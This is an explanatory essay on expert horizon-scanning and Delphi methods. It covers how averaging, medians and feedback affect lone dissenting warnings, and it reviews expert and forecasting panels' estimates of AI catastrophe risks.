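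The speaking order serves the same purpose. Kemp and colleagues asked proposers to wait until at least three others had spoken, which gave the cynics time to introduce the issue more neutrally. Each discussion lasted about ten minutes, so a persuasive proposer who spoke first could have taken up much of that time.

Checking by outsiders puts weak signals at a disadvantage, because an outsider can usually check only what somebody has written down, and for a really new development that may be very little. A cynic who looked into prompt injection in mid-September 2022 would have found little beyond a few posts and pranks, and could reasonably have marked the issue down. A cynic therefore needs to ask what would happen if the claim were true, as well as how good the evidence is.

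### Familiar topics and the novelty question

Panels drift towards familiar issues partly because people find it easier to judge the potential harm of something they already know about. Scorers who are unsure about an obscure issue give it middling scores or disagree widely, while nearly everyone gives climate change a high score. Using one number for both novelty and impact can make this worse, because a scorer who thinks an issue is very important may give it 900 and forget that it is already well known.

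Scoring novelty and impact separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation* (Morrison, Alix and colleagues, 2026), 18 experts cut 79 issues to 36 and then to ten. They compared issues in small groups, once for novelty and once for impact. The organisers then multiplied the two scores, with lower scores being better.

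Multiplication lets an extreme score on one criterion make up for a poor one on the other. For example, with invented numbers, an issue that scores 30 for impact and 1 for novelty gets 30, and beats an issue that scores 5 for both, which gets 25. Something like this seems to have happened with three issues that came close to making the final list, although everyone agreed that they were well known: the direct effects of climate change, more intensive land use, and the decline of varied landscapes. The organisers removed them by hand. The ten issues they published include the effect of artificial snow on mountain plants and their pollinators, which is much closer to what a scan is meant to find.

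A simple remedy is to ask every scorer, for each issue, "Have you heard of this?" Because the answer is yes or no, scorers' views of an issue's importance can't affect it. The organisers can then show the workshop what share of the panel had heard of each issue, or use that share as a cut-off. In the 2026 conservation scan, they treated an issue as too well known if more than 55 percent of participants had heard of it, and three issues exceeded that limit. Participants could still argue for keeping a well-known issue or reviving one that had ranked too low, and they brought back one issue this way.

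The question had much less effect on the 2020 bioengineering scan, which set no such threshold. On average, 71 percent of participants had heard of each shortlisted issue, and 69 percent had heard of each issue on the final list. Most of these issues would probably have failed the conservation scan's test. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because most panelists worked on bioengineering and were writing partly for policy-makers and the public, who knew far less. Still, the list mostly told those readers what people in the field already knew.

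Organisers also have to decide what counts as having heard of an issue. Most conservationists in 2013 had surely heard of elephant poaching, yet the 2014 scan included it because criminal syndicates had sharply accelerated the killing. Asking panellists whether they had heard of elephant poaching would have excluded the issue, but asking about the recent acceleration might not have. Nearly everyone on a panel about AI risks will have heard of "AI-enabled fraud", so a proposer who has noticed a new kind should describe it specifically and keep the general term out of the title.

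### What averaging does

Suppose a panel of five is ranking six AI issues in the summer of 2022 to choose three for its shortlist. One member, a web security specialist, has worked out that text from a stranger could take over a language model. The specialist ranks this issue, issue A, first. The other four don't see why it matters and rank it last. All five rank issue B third.

| Issue | Specialist | Second member | Third member | Fourth member | Fifth member | Mean rank | Median rank |
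|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The panel keeps C, D and B, and drops A. Nobody thought B was one of the two most important issues, but nobody objected to it. Issue A has the same average as F, which no member ranked above fourth. From the average alone, the organisers can't tell an issue that nobody thought important from one that alarmed the only member qualified to judge it.

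The conservation scan now uses the median, which is the middle rank when all the members' ranks for an issue are put in order. Sutherland and Ockendon describe this change as a way to reduce bias, and it does stop one member from pushing a pet issue up the list with an extreme score. But it also leaves the specialist with no influence on A, whose median rank of 6 would be the same if the specialist had ranked it last. To do well, an issue needs the support of more than half the panel.

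Both bioengineering scans used z-scores instead of ranks. The organisers take a person's score for an issue, subtract that person's average score, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the person's scores vary. Like ranks, z-scores make generous and harsh scorers comparable, but they also keep the relative distances between each person's scores. If someone gives one issue 950 and the next best 400, the z-scores preserve that large gap, whereas ranks would record only the order.

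Even so, using z-scores wouldn't keep A on the short list. If the specialist gave it 1,000 and the other five issues almost nothing, its z-score from that person would be a little over 2. If the other members spaced their scores evenly, each would give A about −1.5, and A's average would be well below zero.

Averaging is still reasonable, because most lone enthusiasts are probably wrong, and a panel that published every member's favourite would be back to the long list. But a scan exists to find issues that few people have noticed, and averaging puts those issues at a disadvantage because they are little known.

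### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of how far a panel agrees is Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0, when the members' rankings cancel out completely, to 1, when all members give the same ranking. If *m* people rank *n* issues without ties, then

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Each issue's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In the example, the totals for A to F are 25, 15, 8, 12, 20 and 25, and their average is 17.5, so *S* is 245.5. With five people and six issues, *W* is 12 × 245.5 / (25 × 210), or about 0.56.

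Removing the specialist, the only member who understood issue A, raises *W* to 0.82 for the remaining four. Organisers who treat a high *W* as a sign of quality may therefore be tempted to recruit people who think alike.

Wintle and colleagues calculated a *W* of 0.150 for the first round of the 2017 scan. They call the agreement substantial, but it was small. The p-value, below 10⁻¹⁵, shows only that participants agreed more than they would by chance. They compared 210 pairs of participants, which implies 21 scorers, and 21 people ranking at random would have an average *W* of about 0.05. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The most similar pair reached 0.46.

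An average over many people can be fairly stable even when the individuals hardly agree, because their differences partly cancel out. A second group of 21 similar people should produce an average ranking that correlates at about 0.7 with the first group's, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of an average. The two groups would probably share many of their top choices but would often disagree about issues near the cut-off.

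The 2020 scan gives another reason to distrust the first cut. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues conclude that deliberation shifted people's views. That may be right, although the absence of 13 of the original scorers from the second round could also explain some of the change. But 11 is close to the number expected by chance. Of the 41 shortlisted issues, 21 had started outside the top 20, so a random selection of 20 would include about ten of them.

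Among the issues that reached the workshop, the first-round ranking barely predicted which would make the final list. Issues near the bottom of the long list may well have deserved to be dropped. But those just below the cut were probably not much worse than those just above it, and some might have made the final 20 if the panel had spent ten minutes on them.

### Keeping issues that divide the panel

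Most of these scans let participants save an issue that is about to be dropped. This is the easiest way to keep a lone specialist from being outvoted, but it depends on the specialist being willing to speak up for an issue that the rest of the group has just marked down. Morrison and colleagues gave their experts this option, and nobody used it. Organisers could make it easier by letting each participant save one issue privately and without explanation.

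The organisers could also reserve places for issues that divide the panel. A panel with room for 35 issues might fill 30 places by average rank and give the other five to the remaining issues on which members disagreed most. Disagreement can be measured simply by the standard deviation of the ranks. In the example it is 2.0 for A and 0.6 for F, so a reserved place would go to A rather than F.

Many of the issues that got in this way would be poor, because scores also divide when one member has a pet topic or when the description is so vague that people imagine different things. But five extra discussions at ten minutes each take less than an hour, and they give the specialist a chance to explain the attack to the other four. Reserved places on the published list would be harder to defend. If the panel still ranks the issue last after hearing the specialist, it should probably tell readers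 about the disagreement in a note instead.

Organisers can also publish what they rejected. Kemp and colleagues released the anonymised score sheets for their whole long list, so anyone can look for issues that one person scored near 1,000 and the rest of the panel dismissed.

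## How anonymous rounds change expert judgement

After a scan produces a shortlist, organisers often ask a Delphi panel how likely or how serious each issue is. In experiments, Delphi rounds improve group estimates more often than they make them worse. They also bring people's answers closer together, whether or not the group is right.

### The procedure

The organisers start by writing a questionnaire. If they want probabilities, each question needs a date and an event that someone can later check. Suppose they ask five experts how likely it is that, within three years, a fault in a widely used AI model will stop most card payments in some country for a day. Without "most" and "for a day", one expert might count an hour's trouble at a single bank and another only a national breakdown, so their numbers would not be comparable.

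The experts then answer privately, which keeps loud or eminent members from dominating. Dalkey (1969) notes in *The Delphi Method* that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Reputation is not a much better guide to knowledge. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts ranked one another consistently, but their rankings were poor predictors of who did well.

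A coordinator circulates the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, often with some of the reasons behind them. Many coordinators ask only the people with unusually high or low answers to explain their reasoning. Because the coordinator decides what to circulate, the panel avoids what Dalkey called noise, meaning talk that serves members' own interests rather than helping to solve the problem. The written reasons can also show that somebody has misread the question.

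All the panellists answer again, and any of them may keep their first answer. The organisers report a summary statistic and the remaining spread of answers, so the panel never has to agree on a common position. This relieves some of the pressure to conform.

Organisers also need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, stop when answers hardly change between rounds, or stop when enough panellists agree. Waiting for agreement is risky, because the organisers may keep showing dissenters the majority's answer until enough of them give in.

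### A worked example

In the first round, the five experts answer 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent. The expert who answered 60 percent works on payment systems and knows that several large banks use the same AI model to check for fraud. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways the second round might go.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
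| First round | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 21 |
| Second round, if the experts follow the median | 8 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 13.6 |
| Second round, if they accept the fifth expert's reason | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 36 |

The gap between the highest and lowest answers starts at 55 points. It shrinks to 17 if the experts follow the median and to 40 if they accept the reason. Convergence alone doesn't show whether the panel learned about the shared model or talked the fifth expert out of a warning.

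The narrowing also wouldn't show that the final answer was right. The fifth expert could be mistaken, for example because the banks have backup systems that outside payment engineers don't know about. The panel that accepted the expert's reason would then have converged on a worse answer.

In Dalkey and Helmer's original Delphi experiment in the early 1950s, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, after the organisers made some adjustments. Nobody has been able to check whether the final range was more accurate.

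### Mean or median

A newspaper could use the median of the five first-round answers to report that experts see a one-in-ten chance of a payments shutdown, or use the mean to report a chance of about one in five. If a shutdown would cost a country £1 billion, the expected loss is £100 million using the median and £210 million using the mean. That difference could decide whether a backup system is worth buying.

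The median would still be 10 if the fifth expert had said 95, whereas the mean depends on every answer. The mean is the natural choice for a reader who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right probability.

Dalkey points out that a panel's median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel, and that the mean's error is never larger than the members' average error. These guarantees are modest. If five experts' estimates had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 21 percent, and the right figure was 60 percent, the median would be 50 points too low and the mean 39 points too low, yet the median would still be as good as or better than three of the five estimates.

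The mean is much more vulnerable to mistakes than the median. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people to predict measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One was the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that a diver towed behind a boat would see in two minutes. A member of one ten-person group wrote 60, which by itself added 6 to the group's mean. The participant noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The measured average was 0.14.

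The answer of 60 would have had little effect on a median from the start, even if it had been correct. Organisers with a small panel can print all the answers. With a large panel, they can publish the mean, the median and a chart of the spread.

### Dalkey's experiments

Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method in 1968 on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers asked for figures that they could look up in an almanac but the students were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. The students had to estimate from related facts they remembered. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

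After the students saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again, the new median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, unchanged on 80 and further away on 51. When the median changed, it improved about 64 percent of the time.

Reconsidering the questions does not seem to explain this. The team also had two groups answer the same questions again without feedback. One group's medians improved on nine questions and got worse on nine; the other's improved on four and got worse on seven.

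In Dalkey's explanation, the people who did not change their answers tended to be more accurate from the start than those who did, and they were mostly near the median. Those who changed their answers moved mainly towards the median, and so towards the better-informed part of the group. Dalkey described two forces acting on each person, the "pull of the median" and a much weaker pull of the true answer.

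Feedback makes a panel's agreement harder to interpret. In the first round, groups that agreed closely tended to be more accurate than groups whose answers were far apart. After feedback, the same amount of agreement went with a larger error, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged more than their gain in accuracy justified. Agreement that people reach separately is better evidence than agreement they reach after seeing the median, and readers need the first-round spread to tell the two apart.

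In one experiment, students whose answers fell outside the middle half explained their reasons, and the researchers passed the explanations on. Estimates in this group improved no more than those in a group that received only the numbers. In an experiment with four rounds, answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

Reasons may still be useful in a real panel, despite these results. The students had no books or data, so their reasons mostly added opinion, and Dalkey warned that hard information might have a different effect. The fifth expert in the payments example has a fact that the others don't know but could check.

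### Delphi compared with meetings and simple averages

Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered half of 20 questions in a meeting and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was more accurate on 13 questions and the meeting answer on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dalkey cites a stronger result from Campbell, whose graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators, and groups that could choose how to work were more accurate on two.

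*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, by Rowe and Wright, collects studies by later researchers. The table shows how many studies favoured each method.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Tie | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining answers from people who never interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 2 | 1 |

This is fairly good evidence that a Delphi panel is better than an unstructured meeting, although a count of studies does not measure how much better. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods, so organisers who already use one of those have little reason to switch.

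Rowe and Wright also warn that results from laboratory Delphis are hard to generalise, because the typical laboratory version differs from the method its inventors had in mind. Dalkey used students answering almanac questions rather than specialists who bring their own evidence. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there were few validation studies, and that many failed to describe the relevant conditions.

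### Policy and real-time Delphi

In a policy Delphi, organisers use the rounds to find out where panellists disagree and which assumptions lie behind the disagreement, rather than to reach a single answer. This suits questions about what a government should do, which have no correct answer to converge on.

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI rules with 29 experts in 2024. They asked separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. The experts favoured more citizen participation but thought it less likely to happen, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

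The organisers departed from the usual procedure by letting new people join in the second round and by sharing only general findings from the first. Only 12 of the 19 second-round respondents had also answered in the first. The exercise was useful for collecting views, but it can't show whether feedback changed anyone's mind.

A real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Panellists log in to a website, see the current spread of answers and the comments, and change their own answers whenever they like. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that organisers would soon be able to give each expert a console connected to a computer that would calculate the group's response and send it back.

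The online version of a Delphi panel saves weeks of waiting for questionnaires. But panellists who log in late may see everyone else's answers before they have thought about the question, which leaves no independent first round to compare with the result. Organisers can avoid this by hiding the group's answers from each panellist until they have submitted their own.

### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol, which Kemp and colleagues used for their bioengineering scan, participants first investigate a question alone and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see each other's numbers and discuss them with a facilitator, online or in person. Finally, they estimate again in private, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically.

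Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that people find it hard to clear up misunderstandings when they communicate only through questionnaires. In a discussion, participants can ask what somebody meant. They give up some anonymity, but their final estimates stay private, and the facilitator doesn't ask them to agree.

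Discussion can also spread one person's mistake to the whole group. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined this risk using forecasts of geopolitical events. Discussion made participants' estimates only modestly less independent, and the groups' gain in accuracy compensated for that loss.

The forecasts came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people using IDEA each answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan from prison before 1 April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year.

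Hanea and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this is twice the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. In the payments example, an answer of 60 percent would score 0.32 if the shutdown happened and 0.72 if it didn't. An answer of 10 percent would score 1.62 if it happened and 0.02 if it didn't. Since the score on a single event is weak evidence, the researchers averaged scores over many events.

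Most participants who changed their minds after discussion improved their average score. Those who commented and shared material more often also had better scores, though more active participants may have been better informed. In an earlier test, described in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, Wintle and colleagues (2016) found that IDEA performed well against a plain average and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes.

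After discussion, participants also gave narrower ranges around their estimates, but people with narrow ranges were not reliably more accurate than people with wide ones. Individuals can become overconfident, just as panels can agree too much.

In the reef study, averaging people's answers reduced error more than discussion did. Hemming and colleagues put 76 people into eight groups and asked them 14 questions about the following months, 13 of which they could later check. On their error measure, where lower is better, a typical individual scored 0.042 before discussion. The typical group average scored about 0.031 before discussion and 0.027 after it.

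Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups benefited less. When a group's average moved, it typically moved in the right direction only 52 percent of the time. Discussion did help the groups judge their own uncertainty. They gave ranges meant to contain the right answer 80 percent of the time, and 77 percent of the ranges did so after discussion, up from 69 percent before.

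Choosing participants by reputation would not have helped much. Participants whom colleagues had recommended as experts were not detectably more accurate than the others, and the best performers had come to the study in other ways. Colleagues recommended 85 men and 37 women, but among those who took part, ranges meant to contain the right answer 80 percent of the time typically did so 61 percent of the time for men and 81 percent for women.

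Pooling all 58 people who completed both rounds into one larger panel also gave results no better than those of an average group of five to nine.

Neither the tournament analysis nor the reef study included a group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Dalkey's students did not improve by thinking again, but they had to answer from memory, whereas participants in the tournament and the reef study could look things up between rounds.

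Researchers have also used IDEA to predict which scientific findings other teams will reproduce, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. Like almanac facts, starfish counts and prison releases, these predictions have answers that can be checked fairly soon. The researchers needed such answers to measure accuracy, but none of the experiments asked about a danger that most of the group had never heard of, or one that might take twenty years to appear.

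### Sackman's criticism and the replies

This lack of checkable answers was central to Sackman's 1974 attack on Delphi. After examining about 150 studies, Sackman accused the method's users of presenting "aggregate raw opinion" as systematic prediction. They asked vague questions, accepted snap judgements on complex matters and had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert. Sackman also thought the feedback produced much of the reported consensus through group suggestion, and wanted governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments showed that it worked.

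In 1975, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses to Sackman's report on Delphi. Helmer called the report a vituperative attack based almost entirely on misconceptions. The futurist Joseph Coates replied that Sackman had missed the point, because people use Delphi to obtain considered judgement where scientific knowledge isn't available.

Coates had a fair point about how officials use panels. A minister who must decide this year about a technology that doesn't exist yet can't wait for data, and a careful summary of what informed people think is better than the opinion of whoever the minister spoke to last. But this defends panels as summaries of opinion, not as predictions, so an organiser who accepts it should not publish dates and percentages as though they had a record of accuracy.

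The experiments show that feedback improves estimates more often than it harms them, at least on questions that researchers can check, so Sackman was too dismissive of the Delphi method. But Sackman was largely right about group suggestion. RAND's own data had already shown that participants move towards the group's median much more strongly than towards the correct answer.

Sackman proposed replacing Delphi with better-designed questionnaires and properly controlled experiments. These would reduce vagueness and make it clearer whom a panel represents, but they would not show whether a forecast for thirty years ahead was right. Sackman also admitted to having suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

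### A lone correct warning

If the fifth expert in the payments example is right, the rounds' effect on the warning depends partly on how the organisers calculate the result.

A lone expert has no influence on the median, which rises only if at least one of the three lowest experts moves above 10 percent. Feedback can therefore only help the lone expert's warning in this case, by giving that expert a chance to persuade someone.

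If the organisers use the mean, the fifth expert's warning has some influence at first but can lose it. The answer of 60 contributes 12 of the 21 points, but would contribute only five if the expert retreated to 25. Dalkey's students were more likely to change their answers the further they were from the median, so a retreat is quite likely. People who were closer to the truth moved less than others at the same distance from the median, which offers a little protection.

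Anonymity makes it easier for an expert to give a warning, but the rest of the panel then has less information for judging it. If someone who works on payment systems gives an unusually high estimate, the other experts see the number without knowing about that background. A coordinator could add a short description of the expert's relevant experience to the reason given for the estimate, without naming the expert.

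Asking people to rate their own expertise is unlikely to solve the problem. In Dalkey's study, the students who considered themselves most competent on a question were no more accurate than the whole group.

Past performance is more promising. In the tournament, Hanea and colleagues put each year's best forecasters in one group for the next year. That group did better than the others every year, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a person's record on similar questions can help organisers decide when an outlying view deserves more weight. For a new kind of AI failure there may be no similar questions, but organisers could test panellists on related events whose outcomes will be known within months.

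Small changes to the feedback might protect a dissenter. Dalkey proposed telling each person only where their answer stood in the group, for example that it was higher than 90 percent of the others, so that they would have a reason to reconsider but no median to copy. In the reef study, the facilitator asked the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. The payments panel could go further and circulate the reasons before anyone saw the numbers.

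The organisers should keep the first-round answers and publish the reason given for the answer of 60. A bank regulator who read that reason could ask a few banks which fraud model they use, and their replies would probably settle more than a third round of questions would.

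## What Delphi and forecasting panels have said about AI risks

Most earlier surveys asked experts about the danger from AI as a whole, which does little to help a government decide whether to prioritise, say, fraud or cyberattacks. The Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025 compared 24 risks. On average, its members put the chance that one of these, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at more than one in five. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent, even assuming rapid AI progress. The two panels disagree less than it appears, because their organisers defined "catastrophe" very differently.

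### The panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues recruited by emailing people from a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public self-nomination form, and approaching professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people. Of these, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Candidates needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance, and 228 of the 272 had both.

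Among panellists who gave their details, 79 percent came from North America or Europe, and more than two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine worked for companies that build the most advanced models, so the panel probably knew little about what those companies see before they release a model.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the researchers showed panellists charts of the group's answers, the written comments without names, and a language model's summaries of those comments. One panellist, commenting on misaligned AI, rebutted a view they had read in one of these summaries. What the model included therefore affected the discussion, much as a human coordinator's choices would.

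For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. A panellist might put 5 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
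| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Panellists did this for two scenarios: business as usual, with no extra measures against AI risks, and pragmatic mitigations, in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

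### The main results

The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Panellists with this speciality | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
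| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 10% or less |

The intervals show how much the averages might have differed if Saeri and colleagues had drawn a different group of similar experts. They don't cover the possibility that AI risk experts as a whole are wrong, which is the larger uncertainty.

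Five risks stayed above 10 percent even with mitigations: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). No risk fell below 5 percent. The figure for competitive racing among developers or states fell by more than half, so the panel seems to have thought that fairly cheap measures could greatly reduce it. One panellist suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. But high figures also have more room to fall, and the researchers say their design can't separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce.

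The panel also rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable to the risks, and developers of general-purpose models and governments as most responsible for addressing them. Panellists reached the researchers' threshold for consensus in 81 percent of the cases where they rated a group extremely vulnerable to a risk, but in only 14 percent of the cases where they rated a group moderately vulnerable.

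Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about responsibility to differences in values, which more data would not settle. One panellist, for instance, rated regulators as minimally responsible for AI fraud, arguing that nobody holds judges responsible for crime. Another thought governments were even more responsible than companies because governments are ultimately responsible for protecting the public.

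The published results don't compare first-round answers with third-round ones, so readers can't tell from them how much of the agreement existed at the start and how much came from panelists seeing the group's answers. That difference mattered a great deal in Dalkey's experiments. The raw data are public, so another researcher could make this comparison.

### What counted as catastrophic

A loss of $100 billion would be terrible, but a million deaths would be far worse. Some panellists were clearly thinking of the financial loss. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which treats the $100 billion as a total over five years.

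On that reading, the threshold is easy to reach. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion. A panellist who attributed all of it to AI would have to record a catastrophe based on US losses alone, even if no single disaster had occurred. Hardly anyone would attribute all of it to AI, but the scale has no rule for what share to count.

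Another panellist pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a year's salary of $100,000 would also qualify, even if society were better off overall. A panellist who rated unequal performance between groups asked what the harm should be compared with. For example, a statistical estimate of kidney function that works badly for some patients can keep them from getting a transplant. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, it is much less clear how many deaths to attribute to the estimate.

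The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities covers mass death, large financial losses, the collapse of democracy and several other outcomes. Nobody recorded how much each contributed, so the figure can't be read as the chance of an event that kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the levels may not match across areas. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

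In a trial with six experts, the financial threshold was $10 billion, which some existing harms exceed every year. The threshold was later raised, but this left a gap, so a panellist who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose. A future panel could avoid most of these problems by asking about deaths and money separately.

### Who rated which risks

Panellists rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, from 34 raters for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The ranking therefore compares groups of people as well as risks. If environmental specialists are more pessimistic than security specialists, environmental harm will rank higher than security risks even if the danger is the same. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially worried about risks in their own fields.

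A separate question provides a partial check. All panellists saw the whole list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 percent. Both also rank near the top by severity, which makes these results more robust than the others. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Little more than a quarter of the panel chose even the leading risk, so these answers don't show that experts agree on the biggest danger.

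Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can raise well above the median. They say that panellists differed most over how many points to assign to catastrophe. The typical panellist may therefore have given a lower figure than the headline figure.

### Adding the risks up

Eighteen risks with a 10 percent chance each may sound like near-certain disaster. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

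1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. They didn't ask about the combined probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

The categories overlap so much that one event could count several times. If a company rushed out a model with few safeguards, and a small group used it to design a pathogen that killed two million people, this would be a catastrophe under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. One panellist gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms on the list.

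If the catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5 percent, the largest single figure. The panel's answers are compatible with that number and anything above it, so researchers would have had to ask the experts directly to find out what they believed about the total.

### Risks that did not fit the list

The harm scale had no place for the welfare of AI systems, so the researchers told the 48 panellists who rated this risk to use the human and civil rights column and adjust it where appropriate. Their comments show that they answered at least two different questions. Some considered whether AI systems could suffer, while others considered whether people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed that AI systems could suffer.

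One panellist was more than 99.999 percent sure that the risk to AI welfare amounted to nothing, but thought that if they were wrong, it might involve far more suffering than all factory farming so far. A scale with five levels of harm can't express this view. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned that its low ratings don't mean experts consider it unimportant. They still included it in their headline finding that all 24 risks have more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

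A risk missing from the list altogether is harder to trace. One panellist wrote about software agents that run on people's phones and computers and that websites, banks and governments can't tell apart from their owners. The panellist feared that nobody could verify who had voted, signed or paid. This comment appears under "loss of consensus reality", defined in the list as personalised misinformation that traps people in filter bubbles. The panellist's score was therefore averaged into the results for misinformation, and the charts don't show that anyone raised the identity problem.

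The study's supplement prints selected comments from panellists, usually three to five for each risk. None of them names a missing risk, although one panellist asked for an extra category of people affected by AI, such as someone refused a loan. This is weak evidence that the list of 24 risks was complete, because the procedure had no step for adding another and the researchers preferred comments that reflected a pattern across several experts. They would probably have left out a comment about a new risk if only one panellist had raised it.

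### The forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asking the same groups new questions every few weeks or months. The three groups are AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The risk survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

Most of its questions name an event and a date. The table sets two of them beside the Delphi panel's highest figure.

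| Panel | What would have to happen | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% (medians) |
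| Forecasting Research Institute | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | Experts 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (medians) |

A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so the threshold in the last row is about 800 times the Delphi panel's threshold for deaths. An expert could, without contradiction, give the first outcome a 20 percent probability and the last well under 1 percent.

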